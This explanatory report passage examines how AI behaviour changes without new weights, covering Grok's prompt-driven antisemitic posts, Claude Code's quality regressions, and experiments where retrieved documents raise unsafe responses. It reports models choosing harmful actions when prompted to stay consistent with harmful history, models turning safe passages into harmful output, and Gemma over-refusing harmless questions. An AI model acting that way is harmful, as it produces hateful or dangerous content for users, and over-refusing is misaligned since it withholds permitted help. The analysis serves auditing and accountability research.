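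According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. An experiment in *History Anchors* (2026) makes this plausible. It gave models 100 scenarios in which the record of earlier steps already contained three harmful actions. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose another harmful action. With one added sentence asking for consistency with the earlier behaviour, the same models chose a harmful action 91 to 98% of the time. The harmful history was present in both conditions, much as hateful threads existed on X before 7 July, and only the instruction changed. The comparison is loose, however, because Grok's threads contained other people's posts.

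### Was the cause independent of the language model?

xAI described the July cause as independent of the underlying language model. If this means that the weights did not change on 7 July, it fits the sudden start and the ablation results, although xAI published no figures from those tests. It would be wrong to conclude that the weights played no part. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that toxic output was unsurprising from models that start out training on unfiltered text from the internet. The weights also determine how far an instruction moves a model. The sentence that raised harmful choices by 98 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *History Anchors* raised them by only 14 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

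News reports at first linked the outburst to the "politically incorrect" line that xAI had published at the weekend, and xAI removed that line on the Tuesday. But xAI later blamed instructions that had been added by accident. These were separate from the public ones, as Lawler notes in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*. The prompts that xAI published after the incident again allowed politically incorrect claims but required empirical evidence for them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company evidently did not think the public line was the main problem. However, both sets of instructions were probably in Grok's input together for part of those 16 hours, and xAI never explained how much the public set contributed.

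The historian Angus Johnston disputed that users had manipulated Grok. In *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025), Johnston says that Grok started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, in a thread with no earlier bigotry, and continued while several users objected. This is a good argument that Grok wasn't only echoing users. But the line about not being afraid to offend could still have caused the exchange, in which case the cause would still be a change of prompt.

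### A controlled test of system prompts

The Grok incidents do not isolate the effect of the system prompt, because the questions, the threads and possibly other software changed along with it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts. The 72 prompts came from eight families, such as "answer directly when safe", "refuse what may enable harm" and "ask when the intent is unclear". Each family had three levels of detail, with three wordings per level.

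To measure refusals, they gave ten models with downloadable weights 850 requests, some dangerous and some that only sound dangerous. They then separated two reasons why a model might refuse more often. It might have become better at recognising unsafe requests, or it might just be refusing more of everything. If H is the share of unsafe requests refused, FA is the share of safe requests refused, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

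d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(FA) ]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. The average c was 0.553 with the "answer" prompts and 0.302 with the "refuse" prompts, and it was lower with the "refuse" prompts in all 13 models. The "refuse" prompts therefore catch more unsafe requests partly by making models refuse more readily, which also leads them to refuse more safe requests. With d′ held at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, a model with these average c values would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones under "answer", compared with 82% and 7% under "refuse".

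The study also compares the prompt's influence with the model's. The figures below are partial eta squared values. Each is the proportion of variation associated with one factor after setting aside the effects of the others, and the values do not add up to one.

| Factor | Telling unsafe from safe (d′) | Readiness to refuse (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Which prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |

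The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt, which supports keeping lineage records. But the comparison probably understates what a prompt can do, because the models ranged from one with 4 billion weights to the leading commercial systems, while the prompts were all reasonable instructions and none resembled the May edit. The evidence on leading models is also thin, because the three commercial ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each. A small language model classified the answers, which adds some error.

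The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the API under the system prompts xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Under the 11 July prompt, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompts' effect was limited. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

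### What publishing the prompts achieved

The GitHub repository let reporters quote the changes made the weekend before the July outburst, and it preserved old wordings that researchers could test. When xAI altered the prompts again on 15 July, Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find the line about offending people, which was among the instructions that xAI blamed for the outburst. xAI was updating the prompt repository by hand, and Willison suggested having each deployment update it automatically.

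xAI has not kept the repository current in 2026. In September, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself there, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts, although the company had updated other repositories that same month. In the meantime xAI had added a new model, Grok 4.5, to its documentation on 8 July 2026, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (July 2025)* (2026) records. Perhaps the prompts really did stay the same for almost ten months and through a change of model, but it is much more likely that the public copies are out of date.

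Even an up-to-date repository would not be evidence of what the servers use, because the file on GitHub and the text in a server's memory are separate copies and nothing forces them to match. The published files are also templates, and software can add or omit text when a request arrives. In July the extra instructions came from other code, so xAI could have published the template honestly and automatically and still shown the public the wrong prompt. The operator would have to record the fully assembled instructions at the last step before they reach the model to catch such additions. It could publish a cryptographic commitment to them if it wanted to keep the wording secret.

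Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, but the published versions may be incomplete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five of them with leaked prompts for the same models. The official versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. For Fable 5, the figures were 2,677 and 17,501. Most of the extra text described tools and how to use them, whereas safety was the largest subject in the published versions. Nobody has verified the leaks, but four of the five contained at least 76% of the official version's five-word sequences, so the leaks are probably not invented. The omission matters because the February line in Grok's prompt was an instruction for a tool, web search.

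Outsiders have some ways to check what a service is running, but none can replace a record. Asking the model for its prompt worked in February, but when a user tried it with Grok 4 Heavy that July, Willison couldn't tell whether the model was hiding its prompt, the website was failing to display it, or the model had found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a statistical test that compares two batches of answers to the same questions. The test flagged all 37 cases in which the researchers had altered Grok 4's prompt and none of the 13 in which they hadn't. But it detects only that answers have changed, which new weights could also cause.

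### What a weight-lineage record would have shown

If xAI's explanations are accurate, a complete weight-lineage record for Grok would have contained no entry for the February edit, the May edit or the July update. The entries for Grok 3 would have remained correct whether Grok was answering questions about baseball or praising Hitler.

The record would still have been useful in July. Together with proof that the servers were running the recorded checkpoint, it could have confirmed xAI's claim that the weights stayed the same, for which the public has only the company's word.

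The lineage record alone could also have misled an investigator. Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after xAI switched the bot off (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The investigator would have seen new weights arrive just as the antisemitic posts stopped, and might have concluded that the old weights were to blame. But Grok 4 sometimes gave "MechaHitler" as its surname when asked, because it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

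A lineage record would have been more relevant to another of Grok 4's habits. It often looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its official instructions didn't ask it to. xAI discouraged this with another line in the prompt, but also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder (2025). A new entry in the record could have shown when retrained weights were ready, but checking whether they had removed the habit would have required testing Grok without the extra line.

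## Claude's quality drops, caused by settings, context handling and serving software

A system prompt is only one of the things that can change a product's behaviour while its weights stay the same. In spring 2026 many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. On 23 April the company published a postmortem, an engineering account of what had gone wrong, which traced the complaints to three changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives these dates:

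| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of these changes altered the weights. They affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork (a similar tool for office work) and a kit that developers use to build their own agents, but not the same models called directly through the API. Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would therefore have found no drop in quality.

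### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude models can write out their reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before they answer. An effort setting influences how much they write, and Claude Code sends a value for it with every request. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly worse but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default.

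Claude Code displayed a dialog explaining the change, and users could return to high effort with a short command. Most kept the default, even after Anthropic added start-up notices and a selector. One programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they learned of the change only after the output had deteriorated, and lost about a day fixing things. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Pro subscribers couldn't change the default in Cowork or the desktop app.

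How much a lower effort setting matters depends on the task. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) gave one model two small tasks, three times each at low, medium and high effort, and all 18 runs got full marks. High effort only took longer, by about half on the programming task. But Saxton chose tasks small enough to mark exactly, and notes that published benchmarks show gains from higher effort on long, hard programming work. Some of the loudest complaints about Claude Code came from people doing that kind of work.

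### A bug that discarded earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history and sends it back on each turn, so the input includes both earlier edits and the reasons for them. Anthropic's servers also cache recent input, which makes the next request in a session faster and cheaper. They clear the cache after a period of inactivity.

The change on 26 March was meant to save money when a session resumed after being idle for more than an hour. The servers would have to process the session's history again anyway, so Claude Code would drop the old reasoning once to shorten the history, then go back to sending reasoning as usual.

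Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, the software dropped all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Twenty turns after a lunch break, the model should have had at least the reasoning from those twenty turns, but it had only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software dropped even the reasoning for the current task. Anthropic says this explains the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users described.

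Anthropic believes the bug also made some people use up their allowances faster than expected, a complaint that had looked unrelated. Requests with blocks missing no longer matched the cached input, so the servers had to process more text from scratch.

### A limit on the length of answers

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the change with the new model on 16 April.

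While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line.

Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, say how many runs it did or specify whether 3% means percentage points. If engineers run enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, although that is less likely when two models drop by the same amount. The line also can't explain the complaints from March, since it didn't exist then.

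An outsider could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, though, as they could have when Grok 4 arrived in July 2025. Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the new line, so an outsider might have blamed the new model for any decline that week. But people who stayed on Opus 4.6, whose weights hadn't changed, got the line too.

### Why the causes took weeks to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March and published its postmortem about seven weeks after the first change. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, called the postmortem constructive but remarked on the delay, according to LeadDev.

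The main difficulty was that each change affected different traffic at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Such a decline is hard to measure. Suppose a bug lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% in a tenth of sessions and has no effect on the others. The overall rate falls only to 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer would have to compare about 6,500 sessions from before the bug with 6,500 from after it. If the engineer knew which type of session was affected, about 80 of that type from each period would be enough.

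Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but the reasoning bug lasted another three days. A programmer who kept sessions open all day may therefore have seen little improvement and concluded that the effort setting wasn't the cause.

Many of the company's own staff used builds meant for testing new features instead of the version customers had, and an internal experiment with message queuing made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to the way Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Evaluations probably had little chance of catching it, because they don't usually pause for an hour in the middle of a task. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

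Anthropic's public explanation was incomplete. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on 16 April that Anthropic acknowledged the lower effort default but denied that it was related to a shortage of computing power. The company had fixed the reasoning bug six days earlier, and it added the length limit on the day the article was published.

### What one programmer's logs showed

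The best-known complaint came from a GitHub account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that post. Laurenzo analyzed session logs and argued that Claude Code had stopped researching problems before editing.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the same analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report using 6,852 files from the programmer Ben Vanik's own sessions, covering 30 January to 1 April.

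| | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 March | 8 – 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The postmortem confirms that two changes in March reduced the reasoning available to the model, which supports the general complaint. But it doesn't explain the timing of the decline. In Vanik's weekly figures, reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 3.2 in the week of 23 February and 1.6 in the week of 30 March. About two-thirds of that fall came before 4 March, the date of the earliest change in the postmortem.

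Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave a partial explanation on Hacker News under the name bcherny. Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, so the model now decided how long to reason instead of working to a fixed budget. Cherny also cited the change to medium effort, but that came too late to explain any problems in February. A user replying to another of his posts took it to mean that adaptive thinking had a bug and was allocating too little reasoning. The postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

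New weights are another possibility. Vanik's "good" period began in January and Opus 4.6 came out in February, so at least the earliest sessions must have used an older model. A weight-lineage record could have helped here if the logs had recorded which checkpoint served each request.

Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more in March, across ten projects. The good period provides a small baseline. The report gives 72 edits to unread files as 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 from 8 to 23 March. The count from a script that caught the model trying to stop work early is weaker evidence than it looks. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik had added each of its trigger phrases in response to a specific incident, so it was bound to find more of the behaviour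 that had prompted them.

The report mainly blamed a change that hid the model's reasoning from users, which rolled out during the week when quality seemed to collapse. Cherny said the change affected only the display, and Vanik's data fits that account quite well. The report estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block. By that estimate, reasoning had already shrunk by 67% in late February, before Claude Code began hiding it. The estimate doesn't show why the reasoning shrank, and Anthropic's published account still doesn't fully explain it.

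### Faults in the serving software, August and September 2025

The changes to Claude Code altered what the model received. In an earlier episode, the fault was in the serving software, so an identical request to the same weights could produce a worse answer.

Anthropic published a postmortem of that episode on 17 September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the faults:

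- A routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it hit 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted output as the models generated it. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

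The compiler bug is the clearest example of how output can go wrong when the weights are right. Before the serving software picks the next piece of text, it may narrow the choice to the few options with the highest probabilities. On the TPUs, the software did this with a fast approximate method, which the compiler translated incorrectly. As a result, the software could choose from the wrong options and produce a strange word even when the model had calculated every probability correctly.

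The 16% figure is a peak, and InfoQ gives no share for the other two faults. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report it kept during the investigation, referred only to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September, with the impact increasing from 29 August. Both descriptions may be accurate, but "a small percentage" would have given a customer working in the worst hour a very different impression from the 16% figure. Willison (2025) also noted an earlier serving fault that affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

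### Several configurations under one name

Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code between 4 March and 20 April 2026, accepted every default and kept long sessions open would have gone through five configurations: medium effort, medium effort with the reasoning bug, high effort with the bug, high effort without it, and high effort with the length limit. The model's name and weights did not change.

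Different customers also had different configurations on the same day. On 30 March, a Claude Code session with Opus 4.6 could be running at medium or high effort, with its earlier reasoning intact or missing, which makes four combinations. API customers had Opus 4.6 without Claude Code's settings. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code was delegating subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model with its own weights, rather than Opus, and that the postmortem hadn't addressed this.

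Hardware adds variation too. In 2025 Anthropic served Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs, each with its own optimisations. The company aims for equivalent results on all of them, but the compiler bug affected only the TPUs.

Gradual rollouts create this kind of overlap on purpose. Vanik's logs show one in progress. The share of reasoning blocks that Claude Code hid rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58.4% on 8 March and 100% by 12 March. For a week, one customer on one account was using two versions of the software. After the April postmortem, Anthropic promised to use gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce quality. This is sensible because it limits how many people a bad change can reach before someone notices, but it also means there may be no single configuration for a given date. A record of what was in service would have to list every live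 configuration and, ideally, label each answer with the one that produced it.

### When the operator doesn't know the cause

The evidence suggests confusion at Anthropic more than concealment, at least about the bugs. On 9 September 2025 the company announced that it had found and resolved two faults. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models, and by 17 September the count had risen to three faults. In 2026 it found the effect of the length limit only because it was investigating complaints that had begun weeks before the limit existed. Some users assumed that the company had known what was wrong all along and chosen not to say, and Fortune (2026) reported that they felt "gaslit".

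Anthropic says that in 2026 it immediately confirmed that the API and the systems that run the models were unaffected, and Willison (2026) accepted that the models themselves weren't to blame. Customers had to take the company's word for this, as Grok's users had to take xAI's. Proof that the weights were unchanged would still have left customers with the same possible causes that Anthropic's engineers were investigating.

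A dated history of every build, default and prompt would have shortened that list, since an engineer could have matched each complaint to the configuration behind it. It would have helped less with the compiler bug, which was already in software that everyone thought was working.

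## Experiments that add a document collection to an unchanged model

Companies often give a model documents to consult so that it can use current information, such as this month's fare rules, without retraining. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Because adding or editing documents doesn't change the weights, researchers can run the same model with and without a collection and measure the difference. The incidents at xAI and Anthropic did not allow such a clean comparison.

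### From a question to a passage

The operator prepares the collection in three steps:

1. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model, which is separate from the model that writes the answers, turns each passage into a vector. This is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passages with similar meanings should get similar lists.
3. Software builds an index, a structure for finding nearby vectors without checking every one.

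When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software looks for the k passages with the closest vectors, sometimes uses another model, a reranker, to reorder them, and then inserts them into the answering model's input. Some systems instead rank passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. BM25 is the best-known method of this kind.

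An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the result as

r = G( i ⊕ D(k) ⊕ q )

Here G is the answering model, q is the question, D(k) is the k passages, and i is an instruction such as "use only these documents". The symbol ⊕ joins pieces of text. Without retrieval, the response is G(i′ ⊕ q), where i′ is a different instruction. A weight-lineage record covers G in both cases.

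### What an operator can change

The operator can change the documents, the splitting rule, the embedding model, the index, the number of retrieved passages (k), the reranker or the instruction without retraining the answering model. Several of these changes have large effects.

*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) compared three embedding models on the same 100 queries, using exact search so that the index couldn't affect the results. Any two models had only about half of their top 50 documents in common. Embedding models have their own weights and training histories, and they may belong to another company. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the embedding model as the most influential choice in a retrieval system and lists models from Voyage, OpenAI and Google that developers use through an API.

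Changing the index can matter just as much. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), an agent built on the model gpt-oss-20b searched a fixed collection with BM25. When the researchers indexed only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document, the agent's answer accuracy nearly doubled, rising by 98.1%.

Adding documents can make answers worse. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of research agents, has a collection of about 100,000 documents. When its developers enlarged the collection to 9,771,311, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with one embedding model fell from 10.36% to 7.11%. They describe the enlargement as tenfold, but it is nearly a hundredfold. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports cases in which answers got worse even though the search found more of the relevant evidence.

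### Accuracy with and without documents

The largest gains come when the model doesn't know the answer and the passages contain it. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave 1,000 harmless questions to five open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights. The models answered 3.6% to 9.6% of the questions correctly without documents, and 82.4% to 91.9% when the passages included the answer. When the researchers mixed in distracting passages and limited the useful ones, the scores fell to 20.4% to 33.3%.

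Under the same conditions, the best and worst models were never more than 13 percentage points apart, but each model's own score varied by about 80 points across conditions. On these questions, the passages would predict a system's accuracy better than the name of the model would. That wouldn't hold for questions most models can answer from memory.

Real searches are less reliable than a test that supplies the answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found that conventional retrieval made models' answers less factual and less complete. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and nearly a third of the queries retrieved nothing relevant. An improved pipeline beat the conventional one for all nine models on question-answering tests. Its advantage over using no documents varied and was generally smaller for models that already did well without them.

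### Safe models with safe documents

An and colleagues tested whether adding a carefully chosen document collection makes a model safer, or at least no less safe. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. The collection was English Wikipedia as of June 2024, split into 20,464,398 paragraphs, and BM25 retrieved the top five for each question. A safety classifier judged the responses.

Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, and unsafe responses rose sharply. Retrieval raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses from 0.3% to 9.2% and spread them from 7 of the study's 16 risk categories to all 16.

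The content of the passages explains only part of the increase. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five passages got an unsafe rating from both automated judges the researchers used. The table shows how often six of the models gave unsafe responses.

| Model | No retrieval | All five passages safe | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
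| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The first column covers all the questions and the second only those with safe passages, but this difference can't explain the result for Llama-3-8B. Even if all its unsafe responses without retrieval had been to questions with safe passages, its rate on those questions would have been just over 0.3%. The third column is less certain because it is based on about 300 questions, and most of the unsafe passages concerned malicious software.

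Gemma's low rates are misleading because the model seems to have been bad at using documents, which made it look cautious. It refused to answer 22.2% of the harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, while no other model refused more than 4.7%.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that models gave even when the passages supplied to them were safe. Some models used harmless information for harmful purposes. For example, one model took a passage explaining why people deny climate change and how to answer them, and used it to write a misleading speech promoting denial. Other models added harmful details from their own training, even though they were instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. A single passage was enough to change behaviour, and more passages generally made it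 worse.

The experiment changed the instruction along with the documents, so it measures their combined effect. The results barely changed when the instruction also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, but that instruction still told them to base their answers on documents.

### What later experiments found

Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated some of these causes. They wrote harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia and asked their five models 346 of them under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, and random harmless documents.

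All five models gave unsafe responses most often when the documents contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 41.3% with the answer supplied. The models gave the fewest unsafe responses with random documents, partly because they replied that they couldn't find the information. A longer input alone is therefore not enough to weaken a model's safeguards.

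With the documents on the same subject, three models were about as safe as they were alone, or safer, Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen's output included a statement that the documents didn't contain what the user wanted, followed by harmful instructions that didn't come from them. Qwen ranked third in safety among the five models without retrieval and last with either kind of relevant document.

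This supports the finding that harmless documents can draw out harmful knowledge, but suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. The studies used different models and questions, which could explain the gap between their results. An and colleagues also counted a passage as unsafe only if both judges agreed, so some of their "safe" passages may have contained part of a harmful answer. The newer study is also limited because it ran each test once, on fairly small models, and its three automated judges agreed only moderately.

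Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) report a similar effect from open-web pages in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They gave eight models unaltered pages relevant to harmful requests. Even pages that warned against the behaviour increased harmful compliance by 25% on average compared with no page. On a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), responses averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool and 2.47 when the software placed the same text in the prompt. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so the tool may not fully explain the gap.

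Documents can also make a model too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines models that refuse harmless questions because the retrieved text contains something harmful. Other researchers have shown that tampering with a collection can lead a model to give unsafe answers.

### Committing to a million documents

A deployed system's record could include the document collection by publishing the root of a Merkle tree built from it. *PrivaDE* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which the proof that a document is one of the n in the collection contains log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. For a million documents, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

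Suppose an airline publishes the root R, then sends a customer document number i with its text m and the hashes s(1) to s(20). Using the hash function H, the customer calculates

x(0) = H( i, m )

x(1) = H( x(0), s(1) )

and so on up to

x(20) = H( x(19), s(20) )

At each level, s is the hash next to the customer's own in the tree, and the customer swaps the pair if s belongs on the left. If x(20) equals R, the document was in the collection. The proof grows slowly with the collection. For the 20 million Wikipedia paragraphs that An and colleagues searched, it would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

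If the airline edits one document, x(0) and the 20 hashes above it change, including the root, so the old proof no longer matches the new root. The root changes whether the edit corrects a comma or reverses the refund policy. To find out what changed, an auditor would need the old and new documents, or at least a list of their hashes to locate the edit.

The airline would also have to decide what to put in the tree. A root computed from only the original documents stays the same if the airline splits them differently, switches embedding models or rebuilds the index, so the record would need separate commitments to the chunks, the embedding model and the index. If the documents are secret and short, each also needs its own salt, because a proof reveals a neighbouring document's hash.

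### Proving that a passage was the right one to retrieve

Suppose the collection contains both last year's refund rule and this year's. Each has a valid inclusion proof, so the airline could show the customer the old rule and prove that it came from the committed collection. The proof doesn't cover the passages the search didn't return.

Proving the selection means showing that no other passage was closer to the question. Calculating every distance inside a zero-knowledge proof would show this, but with a million vectors of 1,024 numbers each, it would take about a billion multiplications per question. In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider a full scan impractical, so their system proves an approximate search instead. Before answering questions, the operator sorts the vectors into clusters and publishes a commitment to that version of the index. A search picks the clusters whose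 centres are nearest the question, estimates the distance to every vector in them and returns the k closest by that estimate. The operator produces a proof only if a client challenges the result.

Sorting is slow inside a proof, so the operator sorts the candidates outside it and proves that the sorted list y contains the same items as the original list x. With each item written as a number, the proof checks that

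(α − x₁)(α − x₂)…(α − xₙ) = (α − y₁)(α − y₂)…(α − yₙ)

for a random number α. If the lists differ, the two sides will almost certainly differ as well. The proof then needs to show only that the first k items are in order and that none of the others is closer than the k-th.

The cluster search loses accuracy because it can't find a passage outside the chosen clusters and only estimates distances within them. On a standard collection of a million image descriptions, it ranked the true nearest vector first for about half of the queries. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a search over a graph, in which each vector links to some of its neighbours and the search follows these links towards the question. On the same collection, this search found the nearest vector more than 90% of the time.

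In March 2026, the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* listed verifiable selection as a goal for future research. By September there were several working systems, including *VeriRAG* by Lin, Cui and colleagues (2026), *zkRAG* by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) and *VERIF* by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). The times below come from different hardware and settings, so they show what is feasible but can't be used to rank the systems.

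| System | Index | Collection | Time to prove one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avramov and colleagues | Graph | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 0.8 seconds |
| Avramov and colleagues | Graph | 100 million vectors of 128 numbers | 2.0 seconds |
| Jiang and colleagues | Graph | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 50 seconds, on one processor thread |
| Zhang and colleagues | Clusters | 8 million vectors of 768 numbers | 11.6 seconds |
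| Lin and colleagues | Clusters | 37 gigabytes | 96 seconds |

Text usually needs vectors longer than the 128 numbers used in the fastest tests. Avramov and colleagues tested a complete question-answering pipeline, in which each search took 13.3 seconds at the most accurate setting. Compressing the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answer scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100.

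These proofs leave some gaps. Qiu and colleagues start from the question's vector, so other systems must prove that the right embedding model produced it. The application must also establish which committed version is current, for instance through a public log. Otherwise, the airline could run a correct search on last year's index. Avramov and colleagues guarantee a correct search of the committed index but don't prove that the operator built the index properly. If no links lead to an inconvenient passage, a correct search will never find it.

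Remote attestation could cover the search program instead, but as Qiu and colleagues point out, the operator would have to run every search in protected hardware, even if nobody ever audited one. Neither method can establish that the top passages answer the question, so the medical searches that returned mostly irrelevant passages could have passed all of these checks.

### Live web search

These experiments assume that the operator holds a collection before the question arrives, and researchers often create one. BrowseComp-Plus replaced live web search with a fixed collection to make its results reproducible, and *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) used that collection to build an offline search engine. Some agents in the same study searched the files directly with command-line tools, without an index. A record for such an agent would have to include the tools and the commands it ran.

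Even a source as familiar as Wikipedia needs an exact description, because the name alone does not identify the document collection. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) introduced a set of questions to be answered from Wikipedia and described the collection as tens of millions of documents. *CORE* (2026) used questions from the same set with a collection of 6,083,989 documents. It specified the Wikipedia snapshot (1 November 2023), the minimum article length and the length at which it cut off long articles.

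An operator can't commit in advance to what the live web will contain, because other people control the pages and can change them at any time. The search company can also change its ranking, and the model may phrase its query differently each time. The posts on X that entered Grok's input were live content of this kind. The operator can still fix the search provider, the number of results and any list of permitted sites beforehand.

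The rest has to go into a log afterwards: the query, the time, the results and the exact text that reached the model. The design of *MemMark* (2026), a system for checking agents' stored memories, would suit this purpose. The system makes a commitment to each decision during a session, combines the commitments in a Merkle tree and signs the root. Each entry keeps its own inclusion proof, so an auditor can still check it if other entries go missing.

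The operator could still have recorded a false page, as with any sealed ledger, and in this case the real page may have changed by the time anyone checks.

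## GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores and the effect of tools

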